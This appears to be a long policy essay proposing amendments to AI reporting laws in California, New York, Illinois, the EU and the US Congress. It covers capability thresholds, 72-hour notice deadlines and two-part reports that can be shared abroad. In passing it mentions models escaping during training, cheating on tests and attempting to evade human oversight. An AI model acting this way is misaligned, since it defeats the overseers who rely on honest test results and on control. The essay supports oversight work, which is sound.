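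There were good reasons to leave out the methods, and perhaps the algorithms too. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the companies have restricted access to the research and now plan to convert their own systems earlier, in the first half of 2027. An attacker who knew where to look could start work well before most organisations had finished converting. There seems to be less reason to keep the dates of discovery secret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies won't publish their methods, and The Rupture Brief adds that they are withholding exact timelines. Without the dates, nobody outside can check what "promptly" meant in practice, or how long the US government waited before it told anyone else.

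### When developers volunteer

One could argue that new reporting duties are unnecessary because developers already publish reports on their models and let governments test them. The Astra case supports this view, since few laws would have produced a better warning. OpenAI disclosed a possible "Critical" capability before release, though no law required it to. It then gave AISI a pre-release model with the safeguards off, and AISI published the run counts, the costs and an unusually frank list of caveats, which every government, including China's, could read. The NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risk calculation had changed for all of them.

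Voluntary disclosure also worked in the cryptography case, at least at the first step, when two competing companies told their government about something they could have kept secret. Openness about dangerous capabilities is not unusual in the AI industry either. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and nine of the policies set capability thresholds.

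But the developer controls what outsiders see and what they may repeat. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that redactions had affected the evidence. A government in the same position could send another state a conclusion but not the results needed to judge it. Anthropic might allow more disclosure for a finding about cyberattacks, since the number of successful runs would reveal few trade secrets, but it could refuse.

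Companies can also be open without disclosing what a government would need to warn another state. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last is clearly stronger than the company's best public model, Fable 5.2, according to 凤凰网. That is remarkably candid by the industry's standards, but a foreign government learns from it only that a stronger model exists, not whether the model can break into a water utility. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, with access like that of its own risk teams, to check its practices and report incidents. These evaluators could well see the next finding early, but their freedom to report one that wasn't an incident would depend on terms that Anthropic negotiates and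 can change.

Suppose OpenAI had refused to give AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. AISI could have used the public model after launch, but a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it. The British government would then have had to rely on OpenAI's release report, in which the company could have given a threshold name and a short summary and redacted the rest on security grounds. The AI Office in Brussels would have received the test results, on launch day at the earliest, but Britain would have had no right to see them. The warning could have given the model, its developer, the word "Critical" and a broad domain, but its confidence field would have been blank.

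If Anthropic and OpenAI had kept the cryptographic weaknesses to themselves, a government would have learned even less through these laws. It might have heard from a worried employee, whom California's whistleblower rules could protect, or perhaps from a European Model Report once one of the models went on sale. It might also have heard from another laboratory. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could probably do the same, but it might not tell anyone. A developer that stayed silent to avoid delaying a launch, or to sell its findings to an intelligence service, would probably have broken none of these reporting laws.

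## Amending the laws: what must be reported, and how soon

A legislature could close much of this gap with one new reporting trigger. A developer would have to tell the government when it finds that one of its models has crossed a capability threshold, even if the model has harmed nobody and the developer has no plans to sell it. The trigger would be hard to draft, because someone has to decide where the threshold lies, and a developer that dislikes the duty will look for a way around the wording.

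### Coordinated disclosure

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and allows time for a patch before publishing. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar routine for dangerous AI capabilities after interviewing 66 experts. "Dual-use" here means the same ability can serve attackers and defenders.

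In their scheme, a finder reports the capability to a coordinator, ideally an office inside the US government. The finder is usually the developer, but could be an outside evaluator or an independent researcher. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, such as the agency that protects the power grid or the companies that make DNA to order. The process is private so that defenders can act before attackers learn of the capability or get access to it. O’Brien and colleagues expected five to ten companies to send most of the early reports. They estimated that the office would receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year in total and cost about $8 million a year.

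They illustrate the scheme with an invented case. Partway through a training run, a developer discovers that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, the government's cybersecurity agency checks the result, and officials then use the model itself to find flaws for operators to patch. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. Real operators would probably patch less thoroughly. Still, the defenders have a year to prepare only because the developer reports during training, which no law now in force requires.

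Many of the experts independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues thought this vagueness could lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, which would swamp the office, and others to keep quiet for fear that a report outside the definition would lose its legal protection.

The proposal in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* deals with American companies, law and agencies, and leaves other countries for later work. It does list telling affected governments, one at a time or through groups of trusted allies, as one possible response to a report.

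In the same month, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues asked in *Message Incoming* (2024) whether a laboratory that found a new dangerous capability would announce it publicly, notify the government in confidence or quietly fix the problem before release. They proposed a national hub for voluntary reports. A hub would give willing companies a place to report, which OpenAI and Anthropic presumably needed this year, but companies would still decide whether to use it.

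### Who sets the threshold

Experts broadly support a duty to report threshold crossings, though people in industry are less keen. This finding comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of the 379 experts invited to take part in autumn 2024, 166 did and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

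| If a model exceeds a capability threshold, or who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The company should notify its board | 1.20 |
| The company should notify an independent public body | 1.16 |
| The company should notify the government | 1.04 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
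| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents from the private sector gave notifying an independent public body an average rating of 0.5, compared with 1.33 from everyone else. Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, so the size of the difference is uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.35). The respondents also answered before SB 53 or the EU Code existed, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. But only a large bias could reverse the result on companies setting thresholds alone, which received the lowest rating in the survey.

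Yet the developer's own threshold is the easiest one to write into law. California and the EU Code already require large developers to have thresholds, so lawmakers could add one sentence requiring them to report each crossing. But each company would then decide what it has to report. It could set the threshold very high, or word it so loosely that no result clearly meets it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) found that Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would put a model at its next safety level. xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would lead to a response. A company could also raise its threshold after seeing worrying early results. The law can prevent this by holding the company to the version in force when testing began.

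Relying only on companies' own thresholds would also penalise careful companies, because a company with many strict thresholds would have to file many reports, while one with a single lax threshold might never have to file any. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* that if the law protects only whistleblowers who report breaches of company policy, companies have a reason to keep their policies weak.

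A regulator's list of dangerous tasks would treat every company alike. If governments published their lists, an official in Tokyo could also look up what a French or American threshold meant. But a developer can train or test a model to score just below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is solving 80 per cent of a set of hacking problems, some models will score 78. Respondents to the Oxford survey recognised this danger, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The list should therefore describe real-world tasks, such as taking over a company network from one employee's login, and leave the choice of test open.

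Officials can also list only the tasks they have thought of, and they may take years to update the list. Weil and colleagues recommend regular reviews by a named body with enough expertise, and a clause stating the law's purpose so that later updates can't extend the law to ordinary chatbots. They were writing about definitions of covered models, but their advice applies equally well to a list of tasks.

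An open standard, such as "a materially unexpected increase in capability", would cover dangers that nobody has listed. But the developer writes its own forecasts, so a company that predicts large gains in everything would never have to report. The standard would also miss steady progress. Suppose a model's success rate at taking over a test network rises by ten percentage points with each version, from 10 per cent to 90. No single step is unexpected, so the company never reports. Some of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed worried about this slow accumulation. The solution is to drop the reference to expectations and compare each model with the last one the developer *reported*.

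The choice of threshold makes a difference in actual cases:

| Finding | Developer's own threshold | Regulator's list | Increase over the last reported model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern 4 takes over a test water utility | Report | Report, if the list includes utilities | Depends on what Tern 3 could do |
| GPT-6 Astra takes over AISI's network | Report, since OpenAI rated it "Critical" | Report, if the list includes company networks | Report, since GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded |
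| Weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Unclear from what the companies have published | Report only if officials had thought to list it | Probably report |
| Slow gains over many versions | Report when one version crosses | Report when one version crosses | Report once the gains add up |

None of the three thresholds covers every case, so the law should require a report when a model meets any of them. This will produce some extra reports, mostly under the open standard, which will always be the vaguest. The regulator could reduce the number of extra reports by publishing examples of what developers should and needn't report.

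The reporting threshold should also be well below the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends such a buffer for a hypothetical government-run AI project, and the same reasoning applies to a private company. If the two thresholds are the same, officials hear about the danger only when it is already unacceptable. A drafter might therefore require a report the first time a model takes over a test network, even if it can't yet do so reliably.

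### Models that only the company uses

Developers should have to report a dangerous capability when they find it. Most current rules require a detailed account only when a model goes on the market, but a model can be dangerous before then. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that thieves could take its weights, staff could misuse it, or it could escape during training.

The reporting duty should extend to unfinished versions of a model. If the law covers "a model that the developer uses internally", a company can argue that a half-trained version under test isn't yet in use. The duty should also cover affiliates and outside contractors, or a company could avoid having findings to report by having somebody else run its tests.

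Training compute shouldn't decide whether a finding must be reported. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and a warning about a dangerous result from one of them would be just as useful to a foreign government. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill on Senator Mark Warner's website leaves compute out of its definition of a frontier model. The definition covers any model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so.

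A definition based on capability alone is circular, though, because a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law covered it, and one that never tested would never find out. Size works better for deciding who has to test, because revenue and compute are known in advance. The law could then use capability to determine what a developer has to report. Weil and colleagues recommend much the same combination. Smaller developers could be exempt from testing but still have to report any dangerous capability they found.

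### When the clock starts

A finding could count as made when the first test run succeeds, when a second test confirms it, or when a senior manager accepts the result. The company controls when the last two happen and could spend weeks on either. New York's rule for incidents is better, because a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period. For findings, the period could start when any employee or contractor responsible for testing or safety has reason to believe that a model has crossed a threshold. The company then couldn't delay the start by waiting to tell its lawyers.

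But one striking result may be a fluke, or the model may have cheated. A full report written in three days will be poor, while a one-month deadline would leave the government uninformed for that month. A better rule would require a short first notice, marked "suspected", within 72 hours of the finding and a full report within 15 days. For Tern 4, the first notice would be due on 5 March and the full report on 17 March, 76 days before the planned release.

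These deadlines are not unusually strict. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2022 American law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident, and federal guidelines that give government agencies one hour. The drafters of the FRONTIER Act cut its deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. U.S. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) allows seven days for the report, then requires updates as the developer learns more.

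The receiving office must also be able to handle urgent messages, because a 72-hour deadline won't achieve much if the notice then sits unread over a long weekend. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for critical intelligence, set up in 1959, that within a year cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

### What a delay costs

A late warning describes a model that others may already have overtaken. METR measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If that continues, a delay of *d* days multiplies the longest measured task by

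2^(*d*/110).

| Delay | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | The proposed first notice | 1.02-fold |
| 7 days | Moran's bill | 1.05-fold |
| 15 days | California's deadline for incidents | 1.10-fold |
| 91 days | A quarterly summary | 1.8-fold |

The best public models reached about 27 hours in METR's November results. By the same arithmetic, that would grow to about 30 hours after 15 days and 48 hours after a quarter.

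The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which would put quarterly growth between about 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

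However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of about 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. Today's best models are well past that range, so the unevenness matters less for them. A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks are mostly about software, so they provide little evidence of how fast the danger from biology is growing.

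These figures are strong evidence against quarterly summaries but weak evidence for choosing 72 hours over 15 days, because task length grows by only about 8 per cent over the 12 extra days. The better reasons for a quick first notice are that a thief could copy the weights that week, or the company could bring its release forward, and defenders who need 30 days would lose nearly half of them. The notice should be due within 72 hours or before release, whichever comes first.

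### False alarms

A test can be quite accurate and still produce more false reports than true ones, because few models have any given dangerous capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers test 40 models in a year and that 2 of them have really crossed a threshold. The test detects 90 per cent of true crossings and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other models. On average, the government would receive

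- 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true reports;
- 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 false reports.

Slightly more than half of the reports would be wrong. Suppose instead that developers repeat the test on every flagged model, and that the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of those in the first. The true reports would fall to 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 and the false ones to 38 × 0.05² = 0.095, so about 94 per cent of confirmed reports would be right. However, requiring both tests would miss 19 per cent of true crossings, compared with 10 per cent for one test.

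Assuming that the two tests' errors are independent is probably too optimistic. If a test network has a flaw that makes it too easy to break into, repeating the test will give the same wrong answer. If half of the false alarms came from such flaws, the second test would wrongly confirm about one report, and only 62 per cent of confirmed reports would be right. A confirmatory test should therefore use a different network or procedure, and preferably different testers.

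With the two-step deadline, the government wouldn't have to choose between speed and accuracy. In the example with independent errors, it would get 3.7 first notices a year. The second test would confirm about 1.7 of them and fail to confirm about 2.0. Of those 2.0, about 0.18 (roughly one in eleven) would be true crossings that the second test missed. An unconfirmed notice should therefore stay on file, and the developer should test that model again after its next update.

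Two false reports a year would be a small burden on the government. They would take up some of an official's time, and foreign governments need never hear of them. But if the law covered 400 models, with still only 2 true crossings, the same single test would produce about 20 false reports, and fewer than one report in ten would be right. This is another reason to require routine testing only from the largest developers.

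### Would developers test less?

If a dangerous result leads to paperwork, questions and perhaps a delayed launch, a company can avoid them by not testing for one. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies already hesitate to share results with the government because they fear leaks of trade secrets, damage to their reputations and, in some cases, prosecution. For example, testers could break secrecy laws if a model worked out classified facts about nuclear weapons.

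The duty to report would most discourage accurate testing of the models that most need it, those that developers already suspect will cross a threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sending a report costs a company $5 million in legal work and delay. If 2 models in 40 have crossed a threshold, the expected cost of accurately testing a typical model is 5 per cent of that, or $250,000, which is unlikely to deter a company that has spent far more on training it. But if early signs have convinced the company's engineers that a model will cross, the expected cost is close to the full $5 million.

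Heavy fines for late reports don't solve this and could make it worse. Under Moran's bill, a developer could be fined up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate violation. A report 30 days late could in principle cost about $60 million. Fines that large give developers a good reason to report what they find, but also a reason to avoid looking for anything they would have to report.

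The law therefore needs a duty to test, with penalties of similar size. In the Oxford survey, respondents strongly favoured checking models before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and with each new version (1.30), and had milder support for checks during training (0.83). According to Hastings-Woodhouse, companies' own policies tied new tests to growth in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's framework called for tests at each doubling, Anthropic's at each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at each sixfold increase. A legal minimum could require tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months.

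A company could still comply by testing badly, for instance by giving the model poor tools or too little time. The EU Code already sensibly requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could. Somebody also has to check that they do, and the survey's respondents preferred accredited outside bodies (1.28) to state agencies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

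A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who meet certain conditions, would make reporting less risky for companies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest modelling it on a 2015 American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Moran's bill would similarly keep reports from public disclosure and stop companies losing legal protections by filing them. The safe harbour should cover only the act of reporting. Courts and regulators could not treat an honest report as proof of wrongdoing, but a company that reports a dangerous model and then releases it carelessly should still have to pay for the harm. Weil and colleagues call safe harbours that limit ordinary liability a "risky bet" while nobody knows how large the dangers are.

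A duty to test and a safe harbour work best together. A safe harbour alone would still let a company save money by not testing. A company that had to test but had no safe harbour would have a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour.

### Model wording

The following text combines these choices. The square brackets mark what each legislature would fill in.

> **1. Trigger.** A developer shall notify [the agency] when it has reason to believe that one of its models, with or without safeguards:  
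> (a) can perform a task on [the agency's] list of dangerous tasks;  
> (b) has crossed a capability threshold in the developer's own framework, as that framework stood when testing began; or  
> (c) can perform any other dangerous task materially better, faster or more cheaply than the models the developer has already reported or, if it has reported none, than its best model when this section took effect.
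>
> **2. Dangerous task.** A task is dangerous if performing it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, whether or not a person directs the model.
>
> **3. No harm required.** The duty applies even if the model has harmed nobody, the result came from a test designed to produce it, and the developer does not intend to release the model.
>
> **4. Models covered.** This section covers every model, including unfinished versions, that the developer or its affiliates train, alter or use, regardless of training compute.
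>
> **5. Deadlines.** The developer shall send a first notice within 72 hours, or before release if that is sooner, and a full report within 15 days. The full report shall state whether a different test has confirmed the result. Both periods begin when any employee or contractor responsible for testing or safety has reason to believe that paragraph 1 applies.
>
> **6. Testing.** A large developer shall test its most capable models for the listed tasks before internal use, before release, after each fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Testers shall make at least as much effort to draw out a model's abilities as a likely misuser would.
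>
> **7. Protection.** No court or agency may treat a report made in good faith as evidence of wrongdoing. This does not protect a developer from liability for harm, false statements or failure to report.

Paragraph 2 uses SB 53's figures for death and damage but drops the exclusion for cyberattacks that a person directs. Paragraph 3 deals with the exclusion of deliberate tests, which is reasonable for incident reports but would defeat a rule about findings. The words "reason to believe" and "materially" will cause arguments, but they are probably worth keeping because a rule that required no judgement would be easier to evade.

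### Where the amendment would go

California could start with the annual review of SB 53's definitions, first due by 1 January 2027. The review concerns which models and developers the law covers, so it suits paragraph 4. The Legislature would have to add the trigger itself, preferably as a separate duty, because calling a successful test a "critical safety incident" would be confusing. The change would fit the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and says that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. New York may be able to move faster, since DIGIT can require additional reporting by rule. Illinois would need to amend its law.

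The EU could start by revising its Code of Practice. The Code already requires signatories to set risk tiers and reassess a model that crosses one, so the revision would mainly need to add a first notice to the AI Office within 72 hours. Models that never reach the European market are harder to cover, because the AI Act excludes research and development before release and the Code can't override it. Signatories could still agree to report on those models voluntarily. To bind companies that refuse or never signed, EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act, which would take much longer.

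At the federal level, Moran's bill needs the least change. The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* says that developers would report "dangerous capabilities" as well as breaches and incidents, and that the Commerce Department would use capability thresholds to decide which models to cover. But the reportable events that PYMNTS describes include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, which is a behaviour rather than a capability. Adding paragraph 1 as another category of reportable event would make clear that developers must report a successful laboratory test. The FRONTIER Act could include the same paragraph as a separate duty alongside its incident reports. That act has the advantage of independent verifiers, who could check whether a company's tests were good enough to find anything.

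## Amending the laws: what the report contains and who may pass it abroad

A developer's full report, due within 15 days of the finding, should contain enough detail for an official to write the warning without calling the company. The American states' four-item incident forms are far too brief to serve as a model.

### A form in two parts

The developer would write Part A so that its own government could give it to another government unchanged. The technical detail would go in an annex that normally stays in the country. If the developer filed a single document instead, officials would have to remove the secrets before sending any of it abroad, and they would probably have to argue with the company's lawyers over each line. Intelligence agencies handle a similar problem with "tearlines", which separate the secret part of a report from a version they can share more widely.

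| Item | Part A, for other governments | Annex, kept at home |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, reference code, date of the version | Model's name, and how it differs from the last version |
| Capability | The task, in a sentence that a specialist could picture | Full task description, prompts and software |
| Test conditions | Safeguards on or off, human help, a range for time and cost | Exact figures, and what made the model succeed |
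| Results | Runs started, finished and successful; other tasks tried | Records of the runs |
| Comparison | What people could already do without the model | The data behind the comparison |
| Independent check | Who repeated the test, how, and with what result | The outside testers' own report |
| Affected domain | Kind of target, and who could carry out an attack | The product, flaw or organism concerned |
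| Safeguards | Results with safeguards on | How the safeguards work, and known ways round them |
| Access | Rough number of people, and earliest release date | Names of partners and customers |
| Security of the weights | Any sign of copying; whether outsiders have checked the security | Security level, measures and locations |
| Unknowns | What nobody has tested yet | Planned tests and their dates |
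| Action | What defenders should do, and by when | Details that would show an attacker where to look |

This split adapts a proposal in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) that developers give governments everything, but give other developers and independent experts only the information on risks and safeguards. A report on a safety incident would describe the hazardous use without revealing the model's architecture, training methods, compute or data.

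Their dividing line has to change when the reader is a foreign government. Under their sample list for biology, only governments would see how well a model does at general laboratory skills, but other developers and experts would also see whether it can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. That makes sense if the aim is to get every developer to fix the same weakness. A foreign government may have its own weapons scientists, so Part A should give the result of such a test and leave the details to the annex.

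### Getting usable answers

Kolt and colleagues' lists also supply some of the questions. For cyber capabilities, they would have developers report evidence that a model can find and exploit flaws, write malicious software, trick people into giving up access, copy itself, or break cryptographic systems. If a regulator had copied that list into its reporting form in 2024, the form would already have had a category for the cryptographic discoveries of 2026.

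For biology, Kolt and colleagues ask how much a model improves on existing methods that don't use AI. Developers should answer that question in every domain. A model that explains something any search engine can find adds little danger, even if it gets every answer right. Kolt and colleagues also ask about the test team's size and skills, and about any specialised tools or extra training the model received. These details would help a reader judge whether an ordinary criminal could get the same result.

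Under "results", the developer should give the number of runs it started as well as the number that finished, since a run that stalls may be a failure. Outside testers' runs should go on a separate line. Oakmere's ten successes with Tern 4 come from the only one of its three networks where the model succeeded. Pooling them with the government laboratory's five would give fifteen out of fifteen, which would support a success rate of at least 82 per cent (0.05^(1/15)) and make the evidence look stronger than it is. With separate lines, an official can rely on the laboratory's result alone.

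The developer should also state who could carry out an attack, which is often safe to share even when the method isn't. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC withheld the details of the cryptographic discovery but said, as Martin reported, that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it and that it would remain a matter for national security. A bank could conclude from this that it didn't need to shut anything down that night.

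Developers will be most tempted to leave "unknowns" blank, or to write that testing continues. Narrower questions would make this harder:

- Which planned tests have you not run yet?
- Has anyone made a serious attempt to get round the safeguards?
- Which result would change your conclusion?

### What developers already have on file

A company that follows the EU Code could copy much of the form from its Model Report, which covers the tasks, the scoring, the safeguards and the outside evaluators' work, but it would have to write those parts earlier than the Code now requires. The safety frameworks required in California and the EU already describe thresholds and how the company protects its weights. The Code's incident report includes recommendations to the authorities, and its wording would suit the form's "action" entry. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026)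 lets a developer meet the transparency rules with a larger document, such as a system card (a long public description of a model and its tests). A reporting law should allow the same, as long as the developer cites the relevant page.

Three entries would be mostly new, because no law described so far plainly requires a developer to state how many people can use an unreleased model, how many test runs it abandoned, or what people could do without the model. A company that keeps ordinary records could fill in all three quickly.

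Some of the information exists before training starts. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, the details they couldn't publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight kinds of information that would fulfil this promise:

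1. when training should start and end;
2. the expected training compute;
3. a description of the training data, including any biological sequences;
4. the expected capability level, and whether it will approach a risk threshold;
5. how the company will watch for surprises during training;
6. where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them;
7. the physical, personnel and cyber security measures;
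8. who will test the model, with what resources, and for how many weeks.

Belfield argues that reporting these items would be a small burden, because companies already have all the information and spend months planning large training runs. That seems right for most of the list, though a forecast of capability is less certain than a start date.

The list is useful for a warning because officials can check its entries against each other. Suppose a company reports a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a run of 90 days. If the chips do useful work 40 per cent of the time, the run will take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company had reported only 10²⁶, officials would know to ask about the discrepancy. They would also know to ask what had changed if the company had expected a modest model and its testers then found a dangerous one.

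The developer could send these eight items once, before training, and then include only changes to them when it reports a finding. Nearly all of them belong in the annex. Belfield notes that competitors can infer release plans and costs from training dates and compute. A hostile intelligence service would want to know where the computers are, and a water regulator abroad doesn't need that information.

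Belfield suggests that a company could tell the public whether its security meets its commitments, and give its home government the details, including its level on the five-level security scale developed by the research organisation RAND. A foreign government should be told more than the public but less than the home government. Part A should tell it whether outsiders have checked the company's security and whether anyone seems to have copied the model's weights, but not the RAND level, because a low one would encourage thieves.

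### Who may pass a report on

A well-written Part A is of no use abroad if the office that receives it can't let it go. The current rules differ a good deal:

| Law | What officials may pass on | To whom | Trade secrets and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports and employees' reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Officials must "strongly consider" the risks |
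| New York | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | "Other governmental entities" | Officials may consider the risks |
| Illinois | Incident reports | Same kinds of recipient as California | Officials must "strongly consider" the risks |
| EU | Confidential information obtained under the AI Act | Regulators in countries with a suitable confidentiality arrangement | The arrangement must guarantee adequate confidentiality |

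California may pass on reports that employees make under its whistleblower rules, as well as incident reports, according to the text of the statute on Counsel Stack. If an Oakmere engineer told the Attorney General that Tern 4 posed a specific and substantial danger, the state could send that account to Washington before anyone was hurt. Oddly, it has no such permission for Oakmere's own summary of the same risk. The Illinois amendment has no equivalent rule for employees' reports, so its list of what may be shared omits them.

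New York's wording may reach further. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) mentions coordinating with "other governmental agencies or other entities", which suggests that the drafters had more than state agencies in mind. A report that the office sends to another governmental entity also stays exempt from New York's freedom of information law. That exemption wouldn't bind a foreign ministry, so New York would need a promise of confidentiality from any foreign recipient. Even with clear permission to send its reports abroad, a state would do better to send them to the federal government, because it conducts foreign relations.

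Only the EU rule expressly deals with foreign governments. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, security interests and other confidential information. Paragraph 5, however, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" where necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement is in place and the exchange follows the relevant international and trade agreements.

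A strict reading of "regulatory authorities" could exclude Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, which test models but don't regulate anyone, and the NSA, which is an intelligence agency. China's internet regulator would fit the phrase better than any of them, though it would still need a confidentiality arrangement with the EU. The simplest remedy is for each confidentiality arrangement to name a regulator that will receive the report and pass it to the specialists.

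Paragraph 4 may offer another route. It states that the confidentiality rules don't affect officials' rights or obligations on "the dissemination of warnings", including in cross-border cooperation. But it only preserves powers that exist elsewhere, so an official would still need to find one that allows the warning. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, confidentiality is meant to support "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities, but this refers to authorities within the EU.

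The EU could avoid most of this argument through the Code of Practice. Signatories could agree in advance that the AI Office may send Part A to other governments, and they would then have little ground to claim a breach of confidence. The office would still depend on paragraph 5 for companies that haven't signed. The Act also requires officials to delete data they no longer need, so the EU should make clear that an unconfirmed first notice is still needed until the developer has tested the model again.

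### A clause on onward sharing

The following paragraphs continue the model wording on triggers and deadlines. "The authority" is whichever national body sends capability warnings.

> **8. Two parts.** The full report shall consist of Part A and an annex, on [the agency's] form. Part A shall not include training methods, or anything that would materially help a reader reproduce the capability or carry out an attack. [The agency] may correct Part A using the annex.
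>
> **9. Onward sharing.** [The agency] may give Part A to [the authority], which may give all or some of it to another government without the developer's consent. The developer shall first have 48 hours to object that Part A reveals a trade secret or would help an attacker, unless lives are in immediate danger. [The authority] shall decide any objection.
>
> **10. Annex.** [The authority] may not send the annex abroad, except that it may share a particular item with a government that needs the item to prevent harm and has agreed in writing to keep it confidential.
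>
> **11. Limits on use.** [The authority] shall ask each recipient to agree not to use Part A as evidence to fine or sue the developer, and not to give it to the developer's competitors. The recipient may use Part A to protect people and systems, including by restricting the model. [The authority] may send Part A without this agreement only if the likely harm from withholding it is greater than the likely harm to the developer.
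>
> **12. Public records.** Part A and the annex are exempt from [the public records law], whichever public body holds them.

Paragraph 9 lets the developer object to a warning but not veto it, because the companies with the most to lose from a warning would be the most likely to block it. The right to correct Part A matters because a developer that expects foreign customers to hear about the finding will want to make it sound mild.

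Paragraph 11 is a compromise. If a foreign regulator could fine a company based on a report the company had to file, developers would make Part A as vague as the law allowed. Kolt and colleagues recommend protection from liability for this reason, citing existing protections in environmental and financial regulation. But a government that learns a model can break into its water system must be free to keep the model off its market, and some developers will see that as a bigger penalty than a fine.

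No domestic law can make a foreign government keep its promise. If a recipient breaks it, the sender can complain or share less next time. The threat of receiving less would matter to an ally that wants the next warning, but much less to a rival that expected to get only one.

### What a warning gives away

The main objection to sharing any of this is that even from Part A, a rival would learn what is possible and where to direct its research. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) raises the same problem about leaked test results, which could lead competitors to research they hadn't thought promising.

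The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each government has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a warning while it is still sensitive, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With thirty, it is about 45 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure for any one government, but a warning sent to every government should contain only information the sender could accept becoming public.

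Thurnherr studied what the British and American testing institutes should share with an international network of similar bodies. The method is to ask whether the information includes sensitive company secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. This produces three groups:

- **"No brainers".** The answer to both questions is no, so the institutes should share by default. Examples are standards for testing and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
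- **"Gray area".** At least one answer is unclear and neither is yes, so the institutes should decide case by case. This group includes test results shared after a model's release, forecasts of future capabilities, and detailed test methods.
- **"High trust".** The answer to at least one question is yes, so the institutes shouldn't share with the whole network for now, though they might share with a particular ally. This covers test results shared *before* release, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, early access to models, and model weights.

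A warning about an unreleased model is in the "high trust" group, so Thurnherr would restrict the most useful warnings most tightly. The blank form and its definitions are "no brainers" that governments could exchange immediately.

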